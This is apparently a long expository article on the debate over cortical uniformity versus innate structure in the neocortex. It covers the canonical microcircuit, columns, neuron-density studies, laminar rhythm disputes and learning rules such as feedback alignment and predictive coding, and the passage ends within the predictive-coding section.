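# Whether the neocortex runs one learning algorithm or relies on innate structure

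## What exactly is in dispute?

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In humans it makes up about three quarters of the brain and supports seeing, hearing, deliberate movement, language and planning. Despite these varied functions, the tissue looks much the same almost everywhere under a microscope. Some neuroscientists conclude that the whole sheet runs one general learning algorithm, and that a visual region differs from a motor region mainly in what connects to it. Others hold that evolution gave the neocortex specialised structure, or gave infants knowledge, that a general learner could not acquire in the time available. The two sides often argue about different things, because "one algorithm" and "innate structure" each cover several separate claims.

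### The sheet and its parts

The human neocortex is two to four millimetres thick, and its folds let a large surface fit inside the skull. Anatomists usually describe six layers, numbered I to VI from the outside inwards, which differ in the cells they contain and in where those cells send their fibres. About four in five cortical neurons are excitatory, meaning that they make the cells they contact more likely to fire. The rest are inhibitory and have the opposite effect. Most excitatory neurons are pyramidal cells, which have a roughly triangular body, a long branch reaching towards the surface and an output fibre that can run to distant parts of the brain.

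Signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay structure beneath it. Thalamic fibres end mostly in layer IV, whose cells pass the signals on to the other layers. Pyramidal cells in layers II and III send their output to other parts of the cortex, while many in layers V and VI send theirs to the thalamus, the brainstem or the spinal cord. Some theorists propose that a standard wiring pattern like this, the canonical microcircuit, repeats across the whole cortex. The general plan has exceptions, such as the primary motor cortex, where layer IV is thin or missing.

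Neurons influence one another at contacts called synapses, and a stronger synapse gives one neuron more effect on the next. Plasticity is any lasting change in the brain's machinery, most often in the strength of synapses. A learning rule describes how neural activity causes these changes.

Two units of cortex, the area and the column, recur throughout the debate. A cortical area is a region with its own connections, cell make-up and function, such as the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A column is much smaller, a cylinder about half a millimetre across that runs through all the cortical layers. Neuroscientists define columns in several conflicting ways, and some doubt that they are a useful unit at all.

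### From Brodmann's map to a common function

The German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published the best-known map of cortical areas in 1909. He stained cell bodies and drew a border wherever the look of the layers changed. He described 43 human areas, though popular accounts often say 52. His labels run from 1 to 52, but the human map omits 12 to 16 and 48 to 51, according to *A Protocol for Cortical Type Analysis of the Human Neocortex*. Later maps divide the cortex more finely. A 2016 map based on brain scans has 180 areas in each hemisphere, as Damiani, Nascimento and Pereira (2020) report in *Cortical Brain Functions*. Independent work points to about 200, according to *Pioneers of modern brain research* (2025), and some of Brodmann's areas, such as area 19 in the visual cortex, do not match any functional unit. These maps show that the tissue varies from place to place, but not whether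 the variation affects what the tissue computes.

Vernon Mountcastle, an American neurophysiologist, found columns in the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch in the 1950s. In a 1978 passage that Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* reproduces, he proposed that local circuits do qualitatively similar processing in every neocortical region, and wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...". On this view, working out the local circuit in one region would teach us a great deal about all the others.

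The proposal became widely known through *On Intelligence* (2004), by the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who described it as a common algorithm. Information Philosopher notes that "algorithm" was Hawkins's word, and that Mountcastle had written of a processing function. Mountcastle's passage describes what a circuit does with its inputs, not how synapses change, whereas Hawkins meant a learning algorithm. Mountcastle also left more room for variety than the phrase "common algorithm" suggests. In his later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he allowed modules to differ in cell types, connections and mode of processing between the brain's "large entities", and asserted a basic similarity only within each entity. How much uniformity this implies depends on whether an entity is the whole neocortex or something closer to a single area.

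### A network with two weights

Much of the modern argument borrows its vocabulary from machine learning, and a very small artificial network is enough to introduce it. Suppose that two light sensors feed one output, which should report how bright a scene is. If the sensor readings are x₁ and x₂, the output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ play the part of synapses. The layout (two inputs, one output, a plain sum) is the network's architecture. The weights need starting values, and engineers usually draw these at random: say 0.1 and −0.3. Show both sensors a scene of brightness 1 and the output is −0.2, which is useless.

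Training requires a cost function, the quantity that the learner adjusts itself to reduce. Here it can be half the squared error, ½(t − y)², where t is the true brightness. The learning rule that follows from this cost adds η(t − y)xᵢ to each weight. The learning rate, η, is a hyperparameter, a setting that the engineer picks in advance. With η at 0.1, each weight rises by 0.12 on the first trial and the output moves from −0.2 to 0.04. After a few dozen trials the weights settle near 0.7 and 0.3, and the output is close to 1.

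Any other pair of weights that sums to 1 would have fitted the training scene equally well. Had both weights started at zero, the same rule would have taken them to 0.5 and 0.5. With the second sensor covered, the original network outputs 0.7, while the one that started at zero outputs 0.5. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency toward some solutions over others that fit the same data, and here it comes from the starting weights together with the rule.

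A network's architecture can also make some patterns easier to learn than others. In a convolutional network, which engineers use for images, each unit connects only to a small neighbourhood of pixels, and the same weights apply across the whole picture. This helps the network learn local patterns quickly, wherever they occur. Its weights can still start out random, and before training it is no better than chance at telling a cat from a bus.

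### Five claims under one name

With these terms in hand, five claims come apart that people often run together:

- Shared circuit: cortical areas have the same local wiring pattern among cell types and layers.
- Shared learning rule: synapses in every area change by the same rule, perhaps with different settings.
- Early interchangeability: a young patch of cortex that would normally serve vision could serve hearing or movement just as well.
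- Empty start: the cortex holds nothing about the world (faces, objects, grammar) until the animal learns it.
- Sufficiency: one algorithm of this kind is enough for general intelligence.

Cortical uniformity is the claim that all parts of the neocortex run much the same algorithm with different inputs, outputs and settings. It combines the ideas of a shared circuit and a shared rule. Mountcastle did not take it to imply that one part of the cortex can take over the work of another, and he called his idea unrelated to equipotentiality, the psychologist Karl Lashley's older proposal that it can.

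An empty start does not require uniformity either. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the whole cortex begins with outputs that are useless to the animal, but that it could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still fit that description. He also believes in uniformity, and treats it as a reason to believe in the empty start. One algorithm can learn to do very different things from different training data, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does with text, images and robot control. Byrnes sees no way to explain how areas end up with such different jobs if the tissue is uniform but comes with its content already in place.

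That argument rests on plausibility and has a logical gap. An engineer could build two copies of the brightness network, train one and set the other's weights by hand. A genome might likewise give two areas the same circuit but different synaptic strengths. The genome lacks room for a full list of connections, a limit called the genomic bottleneck. This makes genetically set strengths hard to believe on a large scale but does not rule them out in a few cases.

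Evolved specialisation is also compatible with a shared learning rule. In *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, published in the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, which might train different parts of the cortex. On that view, two areas could adjust their synapses in the same way and still differ from the outset in what they learn to do.

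Byrnes does not think the cortex is sufficient on its own. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch. The hypothalamus and brainstem do not, so any useful behaviour an animal shows before it has learned anything must come from them.

### Three ways to be innate

"Innate" can also mean several things. The standard analysis is *Rethinking innateness* (1996), by Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues, a group of developmental scientists who worked with neural networks. It distinguishes innate representations, innate architecture and innate timing.

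A representation is innate if the genome fixes particular synapses in advance, as an engineer would by setting a network's weights by hand. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, says the roundworm *C. elegans* comes close to this. Genetically identical worms have virtually identical connections, while identical human twins do not.

Innate architecture is coarser and comes at three scales. Neurons have inherited properties, such as their firing thresholds, their chemical transmitters and the rule by which their synapses change. Each region has a certain number of layers and density of cells. Long-range pathways determine which regions receive signals from the eye and which from the ear. Innate timing determines how often precursor cells divide, when synapses multiply and die back, and when each sense begins to work.

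Elman and colleagues thought that research on vertebrate brains had made innate representations in the cortex very unlikely, a position they said might be the most controversial in their book. They rejected the blank slate just as firmly. In their view, evolution acts mostly through architecture and timing, and a mechanism that isn't specialized for any subject can produce a highly specific skill. They also proposed reserving the word "knowledge" for specific patterns of synaptic connections. Under that definition, a child's brain might be strongly disposed to develop an understanding of objects yet contain no innate knowledge of them. A critic can fairly reply that this conclusion depends partly on the definition. If every normal child arrives at the same principles on very little evidence, it matters less whether the cause is called knowledge or architecture.

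In 1994 the developmental psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke wrote that innate systems of knowledge, each with its own subject matter, guide human reasoning, and that learning enriches their core principles. Elman and colleagues, who disagreed with them, read this as a manifesto for innate representations, if "knowledge" meant something that synapses encode directly. But Carey and Spelke's claim was about minds, and it could be true even if the neocortex started empty, as long as some other part of the brain held the principles.

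Learning from scratch is compatible with a great deal of inheritance. Byrnes says the genome may supply the learning rule, the procedure that turns inputs and stored information into outputs, the large-scale wiring, and settings that can change with age. Even the results of learning may be innate in the everyday sense. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize good song but has no instructions for producing it. The bird learns by trial and error, and every member of the species ends up singing much the same tune.

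A brain circuit can be plastic without learning from scratch. In rodents, for example, a connection in the hypothalamus strengthens each time the animal wins a fight, which makes the animal more aggressive. This connection works more like a counter in a circuit whose purpose evolution has already fixed.

The word "start" raises another problem. Neurons are active long before birth, and Byrnes accepts that a fetus may already be learning from sounds, from its own movements and perhaps from spontaneous activity in the retina. If the cortex does something useful on the first day of life, that therefore does not prove it has innate content. Critics of the idea also doubt that a growing brain, which wires itself and adjusts its wiring at the same time, has any moment that corresponds to the random starting weights of an artificial neural network.

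### Where the main positions stand

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticized the idea that the neocortex runs a single algorithm. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) noted that neuroscientists still had no consensus on whether a canonical circuit exists, and saw little evidence that uniform architectures could capture the variety of what the cortex does. They added that software with such architectures had made little progress in reasoning or language. Transformers, which stack many copies of one block, now do both well, but their success doesn't settle whether the cortex has a canonical circuit.

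The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children could not acquire grammar without innate principles specific to language. Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone found that the visual cortex of young monkeys has a map-like organisation at birth, but that its face areas depend on seeing faces. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals owe most of their abilities to evolved wiring and comparatively few to learning.

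| Position | Accepts | Doubts, rejects or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mountcastle and Hawkins | A shared circuit; Hawkins adds a shared learning algorithm | Mountcastle kept his idea apart from equipotentiality |
| Byrnes | A shared rule with varying settings; an empty start | Denies that the cortex suffices without innate steering from below |
| Marcus and colleagues | Some success for uniform networks at classifying patterns | Doubt a single circuit and its sufficiency |
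| Spelke | Innate knowledge of objects, number and agents | Rejects an empty start for the mind; leaves cortical wiring open |
| Chomsky | Innate principles of grammar | Rejects general learning as enough for language; leaves cortical wiring open |
| Arcaro and Livingstone | Innate maps; experience as the source of face areas | Reject innate face areas |
| Zador | Extensive innate wiring, within the limits of the genome | Rejects learning as the main source of animal abilities |

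### What each claim predicts

If cortical areas share a circuit, anatomists who trace connections in visual, motor and frontal cortex should find the same cell types connected in the same order. The areas should differ only in degree, such as in the thickness of a layer. A connection that one area needs for its work and another lacks would count against the claim.

Testing whether cortical areas share a learning rule requires measuring how their synapses change. Physiologists can make two connected neurons fire in a chosen order, record what happens to the synapse, and repeat the procedure elsewhere in the cortex. Faster change in one area would be compatible with a shared rule, because the same rule can operate at different speeds. It would count against the claim if synaptic change in one area depended on a signal, such as reward, that had no effect on synapses in another.

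If pieces of cortex are interchangeable, then surgically moving one to a new site in a very young animal, or redirecting the fibres that reach it, should lead it to take up the new job and do it as well as the usual tissue would. If it does the new job, but badly, both sides can claim the result as support.

Experimenters can test the claim that the cortex starts out empty by withholding an experience. If the claim is right, an animal that has never seen a face should have no cortical cells that respond selectively to faces, unless something else it has seen could have trained them. Skills in newborns are weaker evidence against the claim, because the brainstem may produce them or the animal may have learned them before birth.

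Engineers can partly test whether one learning algorithm is sufficient by trying to build a machine that uses it to master vision, language and planning, with no separately designed part for each. Transformers have come a long way toward this, which makes it much more plausible that a single algorithm can be so general. But they train on far more words than any child hears, so their success does not settle whether a cortex could manage on a child's experience with equally little built in.

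## How similar are the circuits of different cortical areas?

*A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, published in 1989 by Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge, proposed the best-known candidate for a circuit common to the whole neocortex. Its evidence came only from the primary visual cortex of the cat. Other researchers have since looked for the same wiring elsewhere and compared areas by cruder measures, such as how many neurons lie under a patch of surface and how many inputs each cell receives. Areas have a good deal in common, though less than the word "canonical" suggests.

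### The canonical microcircuit

*Dynamics of neocortical networks* describes how Douglas and colleagues recorded the voltage inside single neurons of anaesthetised cats and examined the cells' shapes. A brief electrical pulse to the fibres arriving from the thalamus excited the cells for a short time, then inhibited them for much longer. The researchers could account for these responses with only three groups of neurons, all connected to one another: excitatory cells in layers II to IV, excitatory cells in layers V and VI, and a pool of inhibitory cells.

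Later versions split the groups more finely. The one that Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe also comes from cat V1, and a signal passes through it roughly as follows:

1. Fibres from the thalamus weakly excite cells in layer IV, both excitatory and inhibitory.
2. Layer IV cells excite pyramidal cells in layers II and III.
3. Cells in layers II and III excite one another, send signals to other cortical areas, and exchange signals with layer V.
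4. Layer V excites layer VI and sends the cortex's output to structures beneath it.
5. Layer VI sends fibres back to layer IV and to the thalamus, which closes the loop.

Inhibitory cells take part at every stage. They receive the same excitatory signals as their neighbours, so inhibition rises with excitation and limits it.

The thalamus carries nearly everything the visual cortex receives from the eyes, but its input is surprisingly weak. Only about 4 per cent of the synapses in V1's main input layer come from the thalamus, according to *A DCM study of spectral asymmetries in feedforward and feedback connections*, and most of the rest come from nearby cells. Douglas and Martin proposed that recurrent excitation compensates for this weak input. Cells that the thalamus excites also excite each other, which amplifies the signal.

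A little algebra shows how much this can do. Let s be the input to a group of cells and r their response. If the cells feed back a fraction a of their own activity, then r = s + ar, so

r = s / (1 − a)

If excitation within a group of neurons feeds back a fraction a of the group's activity and inhibition subtracts a fraction b, the response to an input s is r = s / (1 − a + b). With a at 0.8 and no inhibition, the response is five times the input. Raising b to 0.3 reduces it to twice the input. The balance between excitation and inhibition also determines how long activity lasts after the input stops. If the net feedback, a − b, is 0.5, activity falls to a thousandth of its starting value after ten rounds. If it is 0.95, activity is still at 60 per cent. A group with the lower value therefore mainly reflects current input, while one with the higher value also keeps a trace of earlier input.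 Both groups have the same wiring diagram, so two areas could share the canonical microcircuit and use it for quite different purposes.

Outside the visual cortex, activity does not always follow the order in the diagram. *Microcircuitry of agranular frontal cortex* (Godlove, Maier and colleagues, 2014) tested that order in the macaque's supplementary eye field, a frontal area that helps to control eye movements and has no distinct layer IV. After a visual stimulus, current flowed into cells in layers III and V at the same time, and cells in all layers began to respond at about the same moment. The researchers concluded that the area resembles sensory cortex in some respects but modifies the circuit in "nontrivial ways". Even in sensory cortex, input can bypass layer IV. In *Deep cortical layers are activated directly by thalamus*, Constantinople and Bruno (2013) found that thalamic fibres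 in the rat's whisker area drive deep cells directly, and that those cells kept responding when the researchers silenced layer IV.

Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether all mammals share the circuit. The evidence so far fits a family of related circuits better than a single circuit that repeats exactly.

### Columns

Mountcastle had hoped to find a discrete building block of the cortex. When he lowered electrodes straight down through the cat's touch cortex, nearly every cell responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as pressure on the skin or the turning of a joint, at much the same place on the body. When he slanted the electrodes at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually, and he used these shifts to estimate how wide a column of similar cells could be. Haueis (2016) reports in *The life of the cortical column* that scepticism was so strong that Mountcastle's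 co-workers asked not to be listed as authors. In the visual cortex of cats and macaques, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found orientation columns, whose cells respond best to edges at the same angle, and ocular dominance columns, whose cells respond best to input from the same eye.

In 2005, the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research on cortical columns and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". Much of their case rests on animals that lack columns. About 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined had no ocular dominance columns, and some others had them in only part of V1, with no apparent harm to their vision. *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes* notes that squirrel monkeys also seem to have cells that can support depth perception from two eyes,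 the ability one would most expect to suffer without these columns. Rats and squirrels lack orientation columns, but their visual cells are highly selective for orientation. Guinea pigs have barrels, the columns that serve single whiskers in mice, but don't sweep their whiskers back and forth as mice do.

Columns can be easy to miss, which weakens some of these comparisons. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* describes clusters of cells that favour one eye in the mouse, which is usually listed as lacking such columns. But the objection based on these comparisons would remain strong unless better methods also found hidden columns in many other species and in the individual squirrel monkeys that appear to lack them.

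A separate difficulty is that stained tissue shows no borders where responses in the touch cortex change abruptly, about every half millimetre. Mountcastle tried to avoid this problem by proposing a smaller unit, the minicolumn, whose cells were supposed to connect more strongly vertically than horizontally. According to Haueis and Margulies, later work showed that 90 per cent of the synapses lead to neurons more than 100 micrometres away from the minicolumn. In the primary auditory cortex, several response maps cover only certain layers, so they do not form columns.

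Haueis and Margulies think that the column has failed as a universal building block, though the word remains useful for particular structures in particular areas. Horton and Adams went further and doubted that a common block exists. They wanted a painstaking description of each area's circuits instead. Da Costa and Martin (2010) still sought a common block and proposed replacing the column with the canonical microcircuit. The microcircuit has no edges, and it allows neighbouring cells to respond to different things, so most of the evidence against columns does not apply to it.

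### How many neurons lie under each patch?

A simpler way to compare areas is to count their cells. For *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex* (1980), Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in strips of tissue 30 micrometres wide and 25 thick, from the surface of the cortex to the white matter below. They found about 110 neurons per strip, or about 147,000 under each square millimetre of surface. The number hardly changed between motor, touch, frontal, parietal and temporal areas, or between mouse, rat, cat, macaque and human. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many.

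In *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (2008), Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues broke cortical tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it, which avoids judging cells by eye in thin slices. They found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varied threefold across nine primate species and the tree shrew. This is strong evidence against a constant number for all mammals, but it does not show that areas differ within one brain, because each species contributed an average for its whole cortex.

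In *Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates* (2010), Collins and colleagues directly compared cortical areas in galagos, an owl monkey, a macaque and a baboon. V1 had the highest neuron density in every species, and density varied more in the macaque and baboon than in the galagos. These differences don't by themselves contradict Rockel and colleagues, whose claim was about the number of neurons under a given amount of cortical surface, because a thin, dense area can have as many neurons under each square millimetre as a thick, sparse one.

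Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the 1980 counts with modern sampling methods. They found about 100,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortical surface, a third below the original figure, and the number again varied little between areas. Charvet, Cahalane and Finlay (2015), in *Systematic, cross-cortex variation in neuron numbers in rodents and primates*, found more neurons per unit of surface area towards the back of the cortex than towards the front. A study that samples only a few areas can easily miss this gradient.

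The number of neurons under a given area of cortical surface probably isn't strictly constant, at least in primates, where everyone agrees that V1 is different. This matters less than the length of the dispute might suggest, because areas with equal numbers of neurons could have different circuits, and the same learning algorithm can run on a network of 100,000 units or 250,000.

### Differences in layers, spines and cell types

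The layers vary most in the motor and primary visual (V1) areas. In the last third of pregnancy, the human cortex has six fairly even layers. A few areas then change, as the primary motor cortex loses a clear layer IV and layer IV of V1 divides into sublayers. In the macaque, layer IV of V1 has at least four sublayers, whereas layer IV of the prefrontal cortex looks much more even (Castro-Mendoza, Weaver and colleagues, 2024, *Proteomic features of gray matter layers and superficial white matter*).

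Motor cortex, often described as lacking layer IV, may have a form of it. In *A genuine layer 4 in motor cortex with prototypical synaptic circuit connectivity*, Yamawaki and colleagues (2014) traced connections in the motor cortex of mice. In a thin zone between layers III and V, they found cells that receive input from the thalamus and send their output mainly up to layers II and III, as layer IV cells do in sensory areas. An ordinary stain doesn't show this zone as a separate layer, so the wiring of motor and sensory areas was more similar than the appearance of the tissue suggested.

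Pyramidal cells can differ greatly between cortical areas. Guy Elston filled thousands of them with dye and counted their spines, the tiny protrusions that receive most excitatory synapses. In *Cortex, Cognition and the Cell* (2003), he reported that prefrontal cells have on average up to 23 times as many spines as cells in V1, and argued that human thought could not have evolved without such specialisation. A defender of uniformity can answer that a cell with more inputs may still process them in the same way, and spine counts alone cannot show which view is right.

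Work in rodents comes closer to answering this question because it includes recordings of what the cells do. The rodent cortex becomes up to three times thicker from back to front, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Stephen Williams and Lee Fletcher of the Queensland Brain Institute used this gradient to test whether one class of neuron works the same way throughout the cortex. They found that thickness changed a step in the computation. The large output cells of layer V are shorter where the cortex is thin, and they combine signals arriving on their distant branches differently from taller ones.

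Evidence from gene activity is more mixed. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in single cell nuclei from eight areas of the human cortex, ranging from primary sensory areas to association areas, which combine information from several sources. All eight had the same 24 broad classes of cell. According to Castro-Mendoza and colleagues' summary, the areas differed in their proportions of excitatory types, and V1 stood out for its unusual ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells, its greater number of excitatory cell types in layer IV, and its own specialised inhibitory neurons. So most areas seem to contain the same cell types in different proportions, but some of V1's differences are hard to describe as changes in proportion.

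Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, finds that cell types, the electrical behaviour of pyramidal cells and their arrangement into circuits are very similar in marsupial and placental mammals, but that branch length and spine density tend to be higher in large-brained species.

### The wiring map of mouse visual cortex

Until recently, most claims about cortical circuits rested on small samples of cells. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) provides a much larger sample. The consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched videos. They then sliced a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, imaged it with electron microscopes and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and some 523 million synapses. The tissue contains parts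 of V1 and three neighbouring visual areas.

The map gives some support for uniformity within vision. Neurons that respond to similar features connect with each other more often than chance would predict, both within and between areas. The map also shows that many inhibitory cells preferentially connect to particular types of excitatory cell, so the 1989 circuit simplified considerably by treating inhibitory cells as a single pool.

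But all four areas process visual information, and the most important comparison is with areas that have other functions. The block contains no auditory, motor or prefrontal cortex. Long fibres are cut off at its edges, so the source cells of many are unknown. The images capture the wiring at only one moment, so researchers cannot infer a learning rule from them.

Differences between mice and primates are another reason for caution in applying the results to humans. Gilman, Medalla and Luebke (2017), in *Area-specific features of pyramidal neurons*, compared layer III pyramidal cells from V1 and the frontal cortex. The cells from the two areas were alike in nearly every property in mice but differed in nearly every property in rhesus monkeys. A complete map of the mouse's frontal cortex might therefore make cortical areas look more alike than they are in primates.

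### Electrical rhythms across the layers

Some of the broadest evidence for a common pattern in primates comes from electrical rhythms. An electrode between neurons picks up the local field potential, a voltage produced by the combined currents of many nearby cells. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) recorded it at many depths in 14 cortical areas of five macaques. Fast gamma rhythms (50 to 150 cycles per second) were strongest in the upper layers, while slower alpha and beta rhythms (10 to 30 cycles per second) were strongest in the deep layers. The two were equally strong at about layer IV.

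The areas ranged from V1 to the prefrontal cortex and included a premotor area with a poorly developed layer IV. The researchers could identify the pattern by hand in 61 per cent of the main set of 810 recordings, and an automatic method called FLIP found it in 64 per cent. A version of FLIP that lets the frequency bands vary found it in 81 per cent. The pattern also appeared in 53 of 54 marmoset recordings and two of three human ones. It was fainter in mice, where the frequencies varied more.

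Mackey, Duecker and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, challenged the result with their own recordings from the auditory and primary visual cortex of monkeys. They could measure the pattern in 61 to 64 per cent of recordings and called it common but "by no means universal". They found that the crossing point between the rhythms fell in layer IV only 29 to 33 per cent of the time. In the *Nature Neuroscience* version, FLIP located the layer in 40 per cent of recordings from the auditory belt, 32 per cent from the primary auditory cortex and 8 per cent from the visual cortex, according to The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim*.

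Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the critics' data in their reply, *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*. They found the pattern by hand in 66 per cent of the recordings, and in 78 per cent with a revised method. They also objected to the critics' way of locating layer IV, which relied on where current first enters cells after a stimulus. Their own team had instead made tiny lesions with the electrode and later found them in the stained tissue.

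The two sides largely agree on how often the pattern appears, but they disagree about whether two recordings in three is enough to call it ubiquitous and about how well it marks layer IV. The critics have a point about its reliability as a marker in V1, where their results were worst. Of the 24 probe positions that Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues checked against tissue in 2024, 18 were in two higher areas and only three were in V1. At those three, the slow rhythms peaked below the cortex, probably because the electrode was picking up signals from the neighboring area.

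Even if every cortical area had the same rhythm pattern, that would not show which algorithm the cortex runs. The pattern looked almost the same whether the monkeys were waiting between trials, viewing a stimulus or holding one in memory, so it may reflect how cells and currents are arranged across the layers more than what an area is computing. Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues also found that recordings from the same area resembled each other more than recordings from different areas, which they took as a sign that each area is a variation on a common circuit.

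### From anatomy to computation

Mountcastle's case infers similar processing from similar tissue. A test on a computer chip shows how uncertain that inference is. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording analysed the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from early home computers, as neuroscientists analyse a brain. They had a complete map of its roughly 3,510 transistors and their connections. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some losses stopped the game Donkey Kong but spared another game, as Seol (2026) recounts in *The Giant Hippocampus*. Those transistors looked specialised but did generic work that only one of the two programs happened to need. None of the standard methods revealed how the chip processes instructions.

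Both sides can use this example. The chip ran three different games on identical wiring, just as a uniform cortex would handle vision and language with one circuit. But the chip's arithmetic unit and memory registers are made of the same kind of transistor and do different jobs because those transistors are connected differently. Cortical areas that look similar under the microscope could resemble either two games or two parts of the chip, depending on details of their connections that the microscope doesn't reveal.

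It is no safer to infer different computations from different anatomy. Seol does this on a large scale, arguing that V1's dense layer IV suits it to spatial detail and that the thick deep layers of a motion-sensitive area suit it to tracking change over time, though he grants that a border between areas does not by itself reveal an algorithm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives part of a crustacean's stomach, varying the synaptic strengths and cell properties. Very different versions produced nearly identical rhythms. Squirrel monkeys with and without ocular dominance columns may be a natural example of different circuits that function similarly.

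Anatomical comparisons between areas are stronger evidence when someone has also measured how the differences affect signals. The findings from the supplementary eye field and from layer V cells in rodents are therefore stronger evidence against strict uniformity than differences in spine number, however large. They show that areas process signals differently, but not that they learn differently.

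### Do gradual transitions point to one algorithm?

Many anatomical differences between cortical areas are gradual. In *The Structural Model*, García-Cabezas (2019) describes a series that runs from areas with no layer IV, through areas with a thin one, to areas with six well-developed layers, and traces it to development and evolution. Cortical thickness, neuron counts and the densities of many receptors for chemical signals also change gradually over long distances.

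Byrnes takes such transitions as a sign of uniformity, since the settings of one algorithm can change gradually. Unrelated algorithms usually have nothing useful halfway between them, so one would expect a sharp border between neighbouring areas that ran them. A contributor to *Unique regions in neocortex = unique functional architecture?*, a discussion on the forum of Hawkins's company Numenta, similarly compares the differences between regions to hyperparameters. Byrnes later added a warning to his early defence of uniformity, *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), that it contains "a number of mistakes and confusions", but the argument from gradual change doesn't depend on the details of that essay.

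The argument is reasonable, and it explains why so many of the differences are differences of amount. But it has two weak points. First, structure can change gradually even if there are two distinct algorithms, because the circuit for one could become steadily rarer from back to front while the circuit for the other became more common. Second, some borders are abrupt. In primates, the edge of V1 is sharp enough to see in a stained section without magnification.

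Another contributor to the Numenta forum accepts, in *Evolution of the neocortex*, that there is a grey area between adjusting an algorithm's settings and replacing the algorithm. The feedback circuit described earlier falls within it. As net feedback rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the circuit gradually changes from following its input to retaining it. This could be called a single algorithm with one adjustable number if the question is how the cortex learns, but there is good reason to call it two algorithms if the question is what each area does.

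## Could one learning rule do the work of every area?

A uniform cortex would need one learning rule that works in every area. Signals pass through many areas between the eye and the hand, so the rule has to improve synapses that affect behaviour only indirectly. Working out how much each synapse contributed to an error is called the credit assignment problem. Researchers have proposed several ways the cortex might solve it, but they have tested each in only a few areas.

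### Credit assignment

The brightness network described earlier had a single layer of weights. Suppose instead that an input x reaches a middle cell through a synapse of strength w, and the middle cell reaches the output through a synapse of strength v:

h = wx, y = vh

If the target is t and the error is e = t − y, the changes that reduce the squared error fastest are

Δv = ηeh, Δw = ηevx

The change in w depends on v, the strength of a synapse on a different cell. Suppose x is 1, w is 0.5 and t is 1. Then w should rise if v is 0.4 but fall if v is −0.4, even though the two cells that w connects are equally active in both cases. No rule that uses only the activity of those two cells can get both cases right. This is a problem for the simplest Hebbian rules, which strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together.

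Backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all modern artificial networks, solves the problem by starting at the output and working back one layer at a time, multiplying the error by each weight. A cruder method is to change all the weights slightly at random and keep the changes that help. But *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) points out that the effect of any one weight is lost among the effects of the others. This noise grows with the number of synapses, which makes the method far too slow for a large network.

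Copying backpropagation exactly would be difficult for neurons, for several reasons:

- The error has to travel back through connections exactly as strong as the forward ones, and the two sets must stay equal as learning changes them.
- A neuron has one output fibre, which would have to carry both its activity and its error.
- Neurons communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, whereas backpropagation needs outputs that change smoothly with the weights.
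- To learn sequences, engineers unroll a network into a series of time steps and send errors backwards through them. It is hard to see how brain tissue could do this.

The first difficulty turned out to be less serious than it looked. A method called feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections. In the small network above, this means replacing v with a fixed number b in the rule for w. If v starts at −0.4 and b is 0.5, w at first moves the wrong way. But v also changes with learning, and with η at 0.1 it turns positive on the sixth trial, after which the returning error has the right sign. Marblestone and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, feedback alignment does nearly as well as backpropagation on a variety of tasks. However, feedback alignment doesn't explain how neurons would represent the errors.

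### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, and lower areas send back only what the predictions missed. In *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding*, Bastos, Usrey and colleagues (2012) proposed that pyramidal cells in the upper layers carry these errors to the next area, and those in the deep layers carry predictions back.

A stripped-down version has one lower cell with activity x and one higher cell whose activity, μ, stands for a guess about the cause. The predicted activity is gμ, where g is the strength of the downward connection. The error and the change in the guess are

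ε = x − gμ, dμ/dt = gΠε

where Π, the precision, is larger when the error signal is more reliable. With x at 6 and g at 2, the guess rises to 3 and the error disappears.

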